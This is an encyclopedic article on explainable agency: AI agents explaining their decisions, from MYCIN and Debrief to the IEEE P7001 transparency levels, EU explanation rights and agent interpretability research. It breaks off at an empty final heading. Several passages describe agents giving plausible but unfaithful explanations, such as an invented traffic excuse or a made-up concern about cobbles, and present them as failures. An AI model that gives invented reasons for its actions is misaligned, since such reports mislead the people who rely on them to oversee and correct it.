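# Explainable agency: agents that answer questions about their decisions in terms people understand

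## Where the demand for agents that explain themselves came from

Explainable agency is an autonomous system's ability to give, on request, the reasons for its activities in terms that people understand. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) named the ability in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, which begins with a self-driving car that takes an unfamiliar turn and a passenger who wants to know why. The paper also describes a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal to pursue a different one, and whose commander asks for a justification.

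The car is an agent, a system that pursues goals by choosing a series of actions over time. It may follow a plan, which is a sequence of steps worked out in advance to reach a goal, or a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action. Developers often obtain a policy by training instead of writing it by hand. While the car drives, its software can store a trace, which is the sequence of states, actions and observations. A decision trace also records the options the agent considered and the reason for each choice. An ordinary trace would show the passenger that the car turned left at a certain minute and speed, while a decision trace would also show that the main road was an option and why the software rejected it.

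Suppose the car turned off the main road because one of its cameras had failed, and its planner chooses slow streets when the view is poor. If the passenger is told that there was heavy traffic ahead, they will probably accept it. That explanation is plausible, meaning that it sounds right to the listener, whether or not it is true. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision, which here was the failed camera. Many explanations are both, but a listener usually cannot tell from the words alone whether a plausible explanation is also faithful. A passenger who believes the explanation about traffic will expect the car to keep to the main road on a quiet Sunday, and will not get the camera repaired.

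### Expert systems that replayed their reasoning

Programs that explain their own conclusions are some forty years older than the term "explainable agency". MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating infections, reasoned with if-then rules that its builders had acquired from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) showed how a physician could question it with two commands, WHY and HOW. In the sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply: given what it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows the higher-level goal that identifying this family would help to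 settle. HOW shows the rules behind an established fact or, in one instance, gives the reply "You said so". MYCIN could answer these questions because it kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each and why any rule had failed.

Such answers were faithful almost by construction, since the program printed the rules it had used, but they could still be poor explanations. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes work on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered in person. One user asked why the program was temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program's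 explanation routines could not have produced that answer. For a patient with a thyroid condition, they printed a numbered list in which the program added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of these steps were bookkeeping, and the printout never plainly stated that the dose would go down.

Swartout traced the trouble to the way people write programs. The programmer needs the medical justification to write the code, but the code runs without it, just as a cook can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer to derive the advisor's code from medical facts and general principles of treatment. The automatic programmer recorded the derivation, and XPLAIN drew its justifications from that record.

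A simpler way to produce explanations is to store ready-made sentences beside the code. Swartout objected that programmers can change the code and the sentences independently, so nothing guarantees that the sentences describe what the program does. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) turned this objection into a requirement they called fidelity, now known as faithfulness. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, so it has to be generated from the same knowledge the system uses to solve the problem. Moore and Paris also wanted systems to handle follow-up questions, because people who seek advice often do not understand the first answer.

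In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of a related project, Paris attributed the missing justifications to the lack of a design record. System builders worked out specific rules from general knowledge in their heads and did not record their reasoning. One of the project's programs gave advice on Lisp code. A conventional version would have contained only the rule "replace setq with setf", and could not have explained that setf is more general and therefore makes a program easier to maintain. By 1993 Swartout and Johanna Moore were calling for better explanation facilities in expert systems generally, and Langley and colleagues later presented explainable agency as an expansion of that call.

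### Agents questioned after a mission

An expert system of this kind advises on one case at a time, whereas a fighter pilot makes a long series of linked decisions and then has to explain them in a debriefing. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that explains a simulated pilot's decisions after a mission. In Johnson's example, the pilot is on patrol, meets an unknown aircraft, receives confirmation that it is hostile and shoots it down. The user reads a summary of the mission, selects the line "I started using my weapons" and asks why.

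Debrief first recalls the situation in which the pilot made that decision. It runs the pilot's own decision procedure on it, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that the procedure produces the same decision. Then it removes facts from the situation one at a time and reruns the procedure. If the decision changes, the removed fact mattered. Explaining the use of weapons took seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to find which of its properties were, including that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement now permitted an attack. The reruns also reveal alternatives, so Debrief could add that under slightly different circumstances the pilot would have flown closer first.

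This is a post hoc explanation, one constructed after the decision. It is more likely to be faithful than most, because the test uses the same procedure that made the decision. However, Johnson reports that Debrief could miss a decision the pilot made because something was absent. Removing facts one at a time can also mislead when either of two facts would have been enough, because taking away one changes nothing and so neither appears to matter.

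Fighter pilots of the US Naval Reserve tried the system and found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and gaining confidence in it. They also kept asking about beliefs mentioned in the explanations, so Johnson added a question type for beliefs. These were formative trials, meant to guide development, and Johnson gives no figures.

Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described a simpler facility in Full Spectrum Command, a game that trained US Army captains to command a company of about 120 soldiers in a town. The software broke each order to a platoon into tasks for smaller groups and logged every step. In the review after the mission, the captain could click on a soldier and choose from five fixed questions about the platoon's mission, mission status,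 organisation, numbers and ammunition. The system answered by filling in sentence templates from the log. It could report that a platoon was to secure a building's perimeter and then assault the building. As in Swartout's baking powder example, it could not explain why the perimeter came first, because its task knowledge included the order of the steps but not the reason for it.

Debrief handled counterfactual queries, but van Lent and colleagues state that their system ran no "what if" simulations, although Langley and colleagues credit both military systems with handling such queries. Van Lent and colleagues also removed the questions about squads and smaller teams, partly to keep captains' attention on the platoons and partly because the answers showed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. It is unknown whether captains learned anything from the explanations, because the Army's 2003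 evaluation of the game reported nothing about this feature.

### DARPA's programme and the paper of 2017

Van Lent and colleagues called their feature "Explainable AI", or XAI. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon research agency that had earlier sponsored the Explainable Expert Systems project, announced a much larger programme under the same name. MYCIN could print the rules its builders had written, but the most capable systems of 2016 had learned from data instead. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself*, the agency considered the most sophisticated methods, such as deep learning, to be the least transparent, and easily understood ones, such as simple decision trees, to be less accurate.

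DARPA's Explainable AI programme was meant to serve two kinds of user. Intelligence analysts need to know why an algorithm recommends looking into some activity, and people who oversee an autonomous system need to know why it decides as it does before they use it on further missions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective applicants, therefore set one challenge problem in data analysis and one in autonomy. A November 2017 briefing with the same title (Gunning, 2017) listed questions that users would want to ask a system, beginning with "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha), the aim was for end users to understand learned models and trust them "appropriately", so an explanation that raised people's trust in a bad system would not meet it.

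Langley and colleagues published their paper in the year that DARPA's research teams began work. They considered a narrower case, in which an agent receives instructions, carries them out over a long period with little or no human contact, and afterwards explains what it did over the whole period. They thought this far more difficult than explaining single choices as they arise, as a recommender system must. They named Johnson's and van Lent's systems as the nearest precedents, but those agents reacted to events using knowledge that people had built in, and did not have to justify plans they had made themselves. The two-page paper is a proposal and contains no experiment. It sets out four abilities that an explainable agent needs, and Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four.

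### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, disputed the assumption behind most of this work that engineers can recognize a good explanation. Miller argued that the experts who best understand a decision-making model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson, and that leaving the job to them amounts to "the inmates running the asylum". Miller surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and identified several findings that most people in the field did not know.

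When people ask why something happened, they usually mean the question contrastively: they want to know why it happened instead of something else. The passenger who asks "Why did you turn here?" probably means "instead of staying on the main road". The turn is the fact, and staying on the main road is the foil, the alternative the questioner had in mind. A good answer cites whatever made the difference between the two, which in the earlier example was the failed camera. But if the passenger had expected the car to take the next side street, the failed camera would not explain the choice, because both side streets are slow. The right answer might then be that the next one is closed. People often leave the foil unstated, so an agent has to infer it or ask.

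Explanations are also selective. An event may have many causes, and people pick one or two, with some bias. This helps to explain why physicians got so little from a full printout of a program's steps. Selection also makes faithfulness harder to judge. An agent that mentions one cause out of ten is still faithful if that cause helped to produce the decision, but once a designer lets the agent select, it can choose whatever the listener will find most agreeable. Miller adds that causes satisfy people better than probabilities do. If the passenger hears that most cars turn off at this hour, they would naturally ask why.

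Finally, explanation is social. It is part of a conversation, and the explainer fits it to what the listener already seems to believe. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of insects and their relatives. A user asks why a picture shows a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. The user then asks how the program counted the legs, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why the animal could not be an octopus. To answer well, the program has to keep track of what it has already told the user.

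Nearly all of this evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. To extend it to machines, Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them as from a person. This is a reasonable conjecture about what listeners expect, but it doesn't show that a machine's decisions have the kinds of causes such explanations cite.

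### Later work under the name

The two lines of work met at the *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, held online in 2021 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Langley and Miller gave invited talks, and Malle sat on a panel. Contributors used the term "explainable agency" more loosely than the 2017 paper did. A few contributions dealt with agents, such as one on maps of the inputs that influence a learned policy, but many explained classifiers or image models, and one predicted udder infections in dairy cows.

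*Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, a 2024 Routledge collection edited by Silvia Tulli and David Aha, separates explainable agency more firmly from interpretable machine learning. Interpretable machine learning offers insight into a learned model, typically to a specialist, while explainable agency serves a wider public that includes end users. The editors hold that studies with human subjects are the best way to evaluate explainable agency's explanations.

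The term was still in use in May 2026 at AAMAS, the main international conference on autonomous agents. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), a doctoral paper presented there, abbreviates it to XAg and returns to the example of the self-driving car. Here the car is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in from the left, and it brakes hard and stops. It could have slowed gently, or held its speed and expected the other driver to yield. Montese wants the car's explanation to mention both of its aims, changing lanes and staying safe, and the moment when they conflicted and safety took priority. Existing methods mostly assume that an agent pursues one goal at a time. Montese also asks whether reliable explanations are always possible when an agent includes a large language model, and leaves the question open.

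## What an agent must do to count as explainable

### The task set in 2017

Langley and colleagues specify explainable agency as a task in which an agent receives objectives that will take some time to achieve, and background knowledge about the objects, relations and activities relevant to them. The agent must record the decisions it makes while planning, carrying out the plan and monitoring its progress. It must also summarize what it did and how it reasoned, in terms people can follow, and give understandable answers to questions about specific choices.

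A hypothetical robot delivers parcels on a university campus. At 9:40 one morning it sets out with medicine for the clinic, a printer for an office on the third floor of the law faculty, books for the library and glassware for the chemistry laboratory. It must return to its depot by eleven, when another robot needs the charger. Its background knowledge includes the facts that lifts connect floors and that cobbles shake a load. Its planner finds a 50-minute route across a cobbled courtyard and a smooth 65-minute route round the lake. The robot takes the lake route. At the law faculty the lift doesn't come, so after four minutes the robot leaves the printer with the porter on the ground floor and carries on. It returns at 10:49, and its supervisor has some questions about what it did.

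The summary report is a separate requirement because the supervisor can ask only about things she knows happened. If nobody tells her about the lift, she will assume that the printer is on the third floor.

Langley and colleagues assume that the agent makes its own plans by search, generating possible sequences of steps and comparing them. Such an agent has alternatives to report, but many learned agents don't work this way.

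### Four abilities, tried on the delivery robot

Langley and colleagues hold that explainable agency requires four abilities. One is to explain the decisions the agent made while planning, including the alternatives, its reasons for choosing one of them and what it expected from each. Suppose the supervisor asks why the robot went round the lake. It passes if it answers, "The courtyard would have taken 50 minutes and the lake path 65. I expected the cobbles in the courtyard to break some of the glassware, and the lake path would still get me back before eleven." It fails if it answers, "The lake path was the best route," which may be true but includes no alternative or expectation. The expectation is the most useful part for the supervisor. If she knows that the glassware was in a padded crate, she can correct the robot's mistake before the next round.

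Few earlier systems could have given a passing answer. In the follow-up paper *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) noted that Johnson's simulated pilot and van Lent's simulated soldiers linked actions to objectives, but that neither system stated why some activities were preferable to others.

The agent must also report which actions it carried out, at a level of detail that suits the listener, and connect them to its inferences, goals and plans. When the supervisor asks how the round went, a good answer is that the robot delivered the medicine, books and glassware and left the printer with the law faculty's porter. If she asks for more about the law faculty, the robot should add that it called the lift twice, waited four minutes, inferred that the lift was out of order and drove to the porter's desk. Several thousand lines of wheel speeds would be too detailed to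 help her, and "Round complete" would leave out the printer's location, which is the one thing she needs to act on.

Some planning methods make these levels easy to supply. A hierarchical task network, for example, breaks a task such as "deliver the printer" into subtasks such as "reach the third floor", and those into single actions, so the agent can stop at whichever level answers the question. In the 2019 paper, Langley adds that an answer should contain only the detail needed to convey the reasons. Langley and colleagues consider reporting especially important in places such as minefields, the ocean and space. It is harder for a supervisor to check on a robot in these places than on a campus.

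The third ability is to explain how events departed from the plan and how the agent adapted. If the supervisor asks why the printer is on the ground floor, "The lift was out of order" would be true but inadequate, because it explains the obstacle but not the robot's response. The robot could have waited longer, come back later or taken the printer home. An adequate answer would be, "The lift had not come after four minutes, and I could not tell how long a repair would take. Coming back after the last delivery would have added 20 minutes and made me late for the charger, so I left the printer with the porter."

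When asked, the agent should also say what would have been better in hindsight and what it would have done in other situations. The robot might have learned that the lift was working again by 10:25, and reply that it should have visited the law faculty last. It might add that it would have brought the printer back to the depot if the porter had been away. The record of the morning contains neither answer, because neither course of action came up. To answer, the robot has to run its planner again on a situation that did not occur, and the result is reliable only if the planner has not changed. If an engineer updated the software at lunchtime, the robot will describe what the new version would have done.

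Finally, the agent must communicate its decisions in terms that connect with human concepts, such as beliefs, goals and activities, though it doesn't have to store them in that form. A line such as "node 4417 pruned, cost 83.2 exceeds bound 79.0" might be an exact account of why the planner rejected the courtyard, but the supervisor wouldn't understand it. The robot could also fail by replying that it was nervous about the cobbles. She would understand this, but nothing in the software corresponds to nervousness. Langley and colleagues don't discuss this second failure, which is harder to notice because the answer sounds natural.

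They acknowledge that an agent could have all four abilities and still explain itself badly, so they also want people to judge its answers. They also sketch the components such an agent would need, including a memory of its decisions. But the four abilities only imply that the reasons an agent gives must be the ones it acted on. A robot that had picked the lake path at random, and considered the cobbles only when the supervisor asked, could give the passing answer word for word.

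### Genuine reasons and rationalisations

Langley's 2019 paper offers a shorter definition, which requires only that a system can give its reasons when someone asks why it acted as it did. The definition does not mention plans or summary reports, so whether an agent qualifies depends almost entirely on what counts as a reason. Langley asks whether an agent whose decision procedure nobody can interpret could offer a plausible post hoc rationalisation, a reason made up afterwards to fit what it did, and answers that only genuine insight into why the agent acted should count. Langley concludes that agents should make decisions in ways that are transparent and easy to communicate, and that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice".

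Explanations must give genuine insight into the agent's decision, because a supervisor who believed an invented concern about the cobbles might buy padded crates needlessly. But an agent may not have to be transparent to meet this requirement. An explanation can be post hoc without being a rationalisation. Debrief, for example, explained the simulated pilot's decisions by rerunning its decision procedure. An engineer could do something similar with an opaque policy by giving it the same morning's situation with books in place of the glassware. If the policy now chooses the courtyard, the glassware made a difference to the choice, and the robot can truthfully say so.

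That test cannot recover a comparison the agent never made. An agent whose policy maps each situation directly to an action may not have considered the courtyard or formed any expectation about the cobbles, in which case it has nothing to report under the first of the four abilities. Langley's exclusion therefore seems right for questions about which options the agent weighed, but too sweeping for questions about which facts mattered. As worded, it also covers agents that run on large language models, since their policies come from training on very large datasets. Many of these agents write out options and reasons before they act, which looks like the required record, but someone would have to show that those options and reasons produced the action.

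A more basic objection is that people themselves may not meet this standard. Langley introduces the definition by observing that someone who buys a microwave oven or plans a vacation can usually state the choices they considered, why they selected one and even how the decision might have differed in other circumstances. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave reasons to doubt this ability in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and report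 whatever cause seems plausible to them.

If people's reports are often rationalisations, then Langley's rule would disqualify many of the humans whose ability machines are supposed to match. Langley concedes that retrospective reports are "seldom perfect" but maintains that they often reveal important parts of the decision process. That concession is too mild for the stocking study, in which shoppers left out what had influenced them and then denied it. But the shoppers were making a quick judgement, and the study doesn't show that people misreport the steps of a deliberate plan, such as one for a vacation they spent a week planning.

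The shoppers had no record of what had influenced their choices, but engineers can build a robot that stores one as it decides, so it is reasonable to expect more of the robot. Langley and colleagues compare such records to think-aloud protocols, in which people describe their thoughts while they solve a problem instead of reconstructing them later.

The stockings example creates a difficulty for anyone who takes human explanations as the model of a good answer. Suppose both routes had scored exactly the same, and the planner had chosen the lake path because it came first in a list. A faithful answer would give that as the reason. List order resembles what really influenced the shoppers, but a supervisor would probably find the answer odd and unsatisfying. A robot that had learned to give the sort of reasons people give would be more likely to mention the cobbles.

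### The IEEE standard on transparency

"Genuine insight" is hard to inspect, and engineers who write standards need something that an assessor can check. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems for the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that publishes technical standards. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from an autonomous system, or its designers, to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and meaningful to the person who receives it. The draft treats explainability as a part of transparency and defines it as the extent to which people who are not experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making.

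"Honest" information cannot be false or deceptive, so an invented reason would not qualify, as in Langley's account. But the designers may supply the information, so a printed manual can count as transparency, whereas explainable agency requires the agent itself to answer questions about its decisions.

The draft identifies five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group, it defines a scale of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable). Winfield and colleagues give these shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots.

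| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
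| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | A log that also includes the reasons for high-level decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools to help visualise the log |

At level 3 for end users, the robot explains its previous action in speech or on a display. A passer-by who sees the delivery robot turn away from the lift could press a button and learn why. The supervisor's questions go beyond this level because they come after the round and concern decisions from an hour earlier. At level 4, the robot answers hypothetical questions. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a care robot what it would do if they fell down. The answers would help that person predict the robot's behaviour. This overlaps with the third ability that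 Langley and colleagues set out, but no end-user level requires a robot to list the alternatives it considered, summarise its activities or explain how it departed from a plan.

The closest requirement to a decision trace is level 4 for accident investigators, where the log must include reasons. Each investigator level includes the ones below it, but the levels for end users are not cumulative, and the draft treats the stakeholder groups as independent. A manufacturer could therefore install a "why did you just do that?" button on a robot that logs no reasons. The general definition would still require honest answers, but the assessor tests each level by checking whether the specified feature is demonstrably present, and the shortened levels don't require the button's answers to be based on a record.

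Some members of the group that drafted the standard questioned whether an explanation is desirable when a plain log is available, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and could introduce errors or bias. But a plain log, such as the several thousand lines of wheel speeds, is of little use to the supervisor.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a suitable manual and no other feature would pass. Winfield and colleagues accept that merely stating compliance would be misleading, and want manufacturers to give the level for each group instead. The level a system should reach depends on the harm it could do. In their example of a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals, the imaginary manufacturer stops at level 2 for users because the robot has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds.

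In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for end users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. The drafters intended this because they wanted the standard to challenge designers. The table lists the levels from that draft. The final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), appeared in March 2022 as standard 7001-2021. It also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Its wording may differ from the draft's.

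### Rights to an explanation in EU law

Compliance with an IEEE standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. European Union law does create enforceable rights to an explanation, but a company or public authority has to provide it, and an employee may write it. Langley imagined self-driving cars that would one day defend themselves in civil suits. This would test their ability to explain their conduct by society's norms, which is called justified agency in the 2019 paper.

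One of these rights comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 15(1)(h) lets that person ask the controller, the organisation responsible for processing the data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much this phrase required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice held that it amounts to "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision mechanism works and of the result it reached.

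The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked how the company had assessed her, it said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had apparently rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court that referred the case noted clear signs that the company's information was false.

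The Court of Justice ruled that the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the real assessment differed from the one the company described to the customer, the company must explain how it reached the real one. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that condition. A controller must explain even complex processing, so an organisation that uses an opaque learned model has the same duty as one that uses a simple points system.

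The Court of Justice suggested that one way a controller could explain a credit profile is to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how.

It is harder for the person to check whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the formula, the value it assigned to the customer for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list or prescribe another way for her to check. It ruled that a controller who claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information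 to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket rule denying access whenever trade secrets are at stake.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right, set out in *Article 86* of the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It applies when a deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

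Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 of the AI Act can apply when a human makes the final decision with a system's help, because the decision only has to be based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which are used in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed in the annex. A supervisor who wants to know why a robot went round the lake would have no claim under either law, since the choice of route has no legal or comparable effect on her.

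In practice, people will probably be unable to rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and nothing in it gives Article 86 a later date. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore appears to apply already, but with no high-risk systems for it to apply to. A working paper in the Council of the EU's documents, on the proposed postponement, supports this reading. It states that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, although duties such as Article 86 "may already apply".

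Even then, it may not apply to many existing systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's amended rules, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems that were in service before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

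## How explaining an agent's decisions differs from explaining a model's internals

When an agent runs on a learned model, people can look for an explanation of what it did by asking the agent or by examining the model. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the delivery robot's planner with a large neural network, and the robot takes the lake route again. The supervisor can ask the robot why. An engineer can instead examine the model's internals, which include its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) and attributions (scores for how much each part of the input influenced the output).

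The supervisor might learn that the robot took the lake path to keep the glassware from breaking. The engineer might learn that a pattern of activations in one layer grew stronger when the map showed cobbles, and that this lowered the courtyard route's score. Both explanations could be true, but deriving either one from the other would take further work.

### Five differences

The table fills out the distinction that Tulli and Aha's Routledge collection draws between explainable agency and interpretable machine learning.

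| | Explainable agency | Interpretable machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What is explained | A course of action and the choices within it | A learned model, often one output at a time |
| Vocabulary | Goals, beliefs, plans and options | Input features, weights and activations |
| Audience | End users and other people without technical training | Usually experts in machine learning |
| Form | Summaries and answers to questions | An analysis, such as a ranking of features or a diagram of a circuit |
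| Test | Studies with people | Measurements on the model |

These are differences of emphasis. The collection has a chapter on learned agents whose policies take the form of decision trees, which an expert can inspect as a model and a user can follow as a series of reasons. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers on the field and found no agreement on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Their own definition of explainability allows data scientists as an audience. They credit only one of the 58 papers with proposing explainable agency, then still a marginal topic, as a research direction.

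The difference in vocabulary is the hardest to bridge. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason why it would not be enough for the engineer to put the analysis into plain words for the supervisor. One popular tool for such analysis is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-encodes a model's activations as a much longer list of units, nearly all of them inactive at any moment. In a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that Chalmers discusses, the longest list had 34 million units, with only around 100 active at a time. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

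Such units mostly stand for concepts, whereas a reason is usually a belief or a goal. Chalmers points out that if the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the system believes, aims for or merely supposes. An engineer who finds active units for cobbles and broken glass in the robot's network does not yet know whether they reflect a prediction that a flask will break, a goal of preventing that or a belief that one is already broken. The supervisor needs to know which, because a flask that is already broken is no reason to go round the lake.

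### A single output and a whole trajectory

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, state the difference in what is explained formally. A classifier implements a fixed mapping

y = f(x)

from an input x to an output y, and an explanation concerns one such pair. An agent produces a trajectory

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is what it then observes. In the robot's case, a state might include its position, its load and the time, an action might be calling the lift, and the observation might be that the lift has not come. Success and failure belong to the whole trajectory. Calling the lift was a sensible action on a round that nevertheless left a printer on the wrong floor.

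The two kinds of explanation are more closely related than the notation suggests. At each step the agent's model still maps an input to an output, so an engineer could apply the usual methods to the moment when the robot called the lift. But each action changes what the agent observes next, and an explanation of one step leaves out this effect. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that single-step explanations can be informative if they come with the actions available, the state that influenced the choice and a way to combine the steps into an account of the whole run.

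Chaduvula and colleagues begin their experiments with a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and other work. They used two feature attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP credits each feature with the average change in the output when it is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. To measure stability, they perturbed the inputs and compared the feature rankings before and after, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.86 and a small neural network 0.61. These scores are measurements on the model, and they don't show whether the rankings are correct.

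The agent traces came from 50 airline customer-service tasks attempted by OpenAI's o4-mini and 33 web research tasks attempted by GPT-4.1. GPT-5 then checked each trace, without information about whether the run had succeeded, for violations of six requirements, such as choosing suitable tools, following the agent's plan and tracking the state of the task consistently.

In the airline tasks, losing track of the state was the violation most closely associated with failure. The judge found it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time and runs without it 73.5%, a relative drop of 49%, as the paper's abstract reports. These percentages are based on small numbers, 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. Some violations were more common in successful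 runs. The judge found incorrect tool use in 45% of successes and 32% of failures, possibly because the successful agents attempted more complex operations.

The web tasks support much weaker conclusions, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge found a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failed runs and in neither of the successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues call such mistakes decisive, but two successes are too few to establish that.

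To compare the approaches, they reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one per requirement, and trained a simple statistical model to predict success from them. SHAP ranked alignment with the user's intent highest (0.47), followed by state tracking and correct tool use (both 0.42), with the other three at 0.12 or below. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can summarise what tends to matter across many runs but cannot find where a particular run went wrong, whereas a judge reading the trace can.

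The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the trace. SHAP explained the statistical model's predictions using six values per run, while the judge had the full record of what the agent did. Nobody applied attribution to the agent's own model at the step where a run failed, so the experiment does not show that attribution would be useless there. Nobody independently checked whether the judge had diagnosed individual failures correctly, either. Explainable agency also requires explaining why an agent made a decision, which a diagnosis of failure may not do. For example, if the judge finds that an agent lost track of a customer's booking, the customer knows what went wrong but not why the agent chose that particular flight.

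*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more theoretical case against applying SHAP to an agent's components. Like most of Chaduvula's group, Zhu and Gandhi work at the Vector Institute in Toronto, so the two papers are not fully independent. SHAP needs a value for every combination of components, and n components have 2ⁿ combinations. But an agent whose planner depends on its perception cannot run without perception, so most combinations are undefined or fail. This objection needs some refinement, because the calculation still works if engineers count every incomplete combination as a failure. However, four indispensable components would then each receive exactly a quarter of the credit, whichever one was at fault.

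Zhu and colleagues make a stronger point about time. A perception error may narrow the agent's reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool two steps after that, and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. For example, a robot that misreads a door number may later deliver a parcel to the wrong office. Because the delivery fits everything in the robot's state at that moment, an explanation of that action alone would make it look correct.

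### How Claude added two numbers

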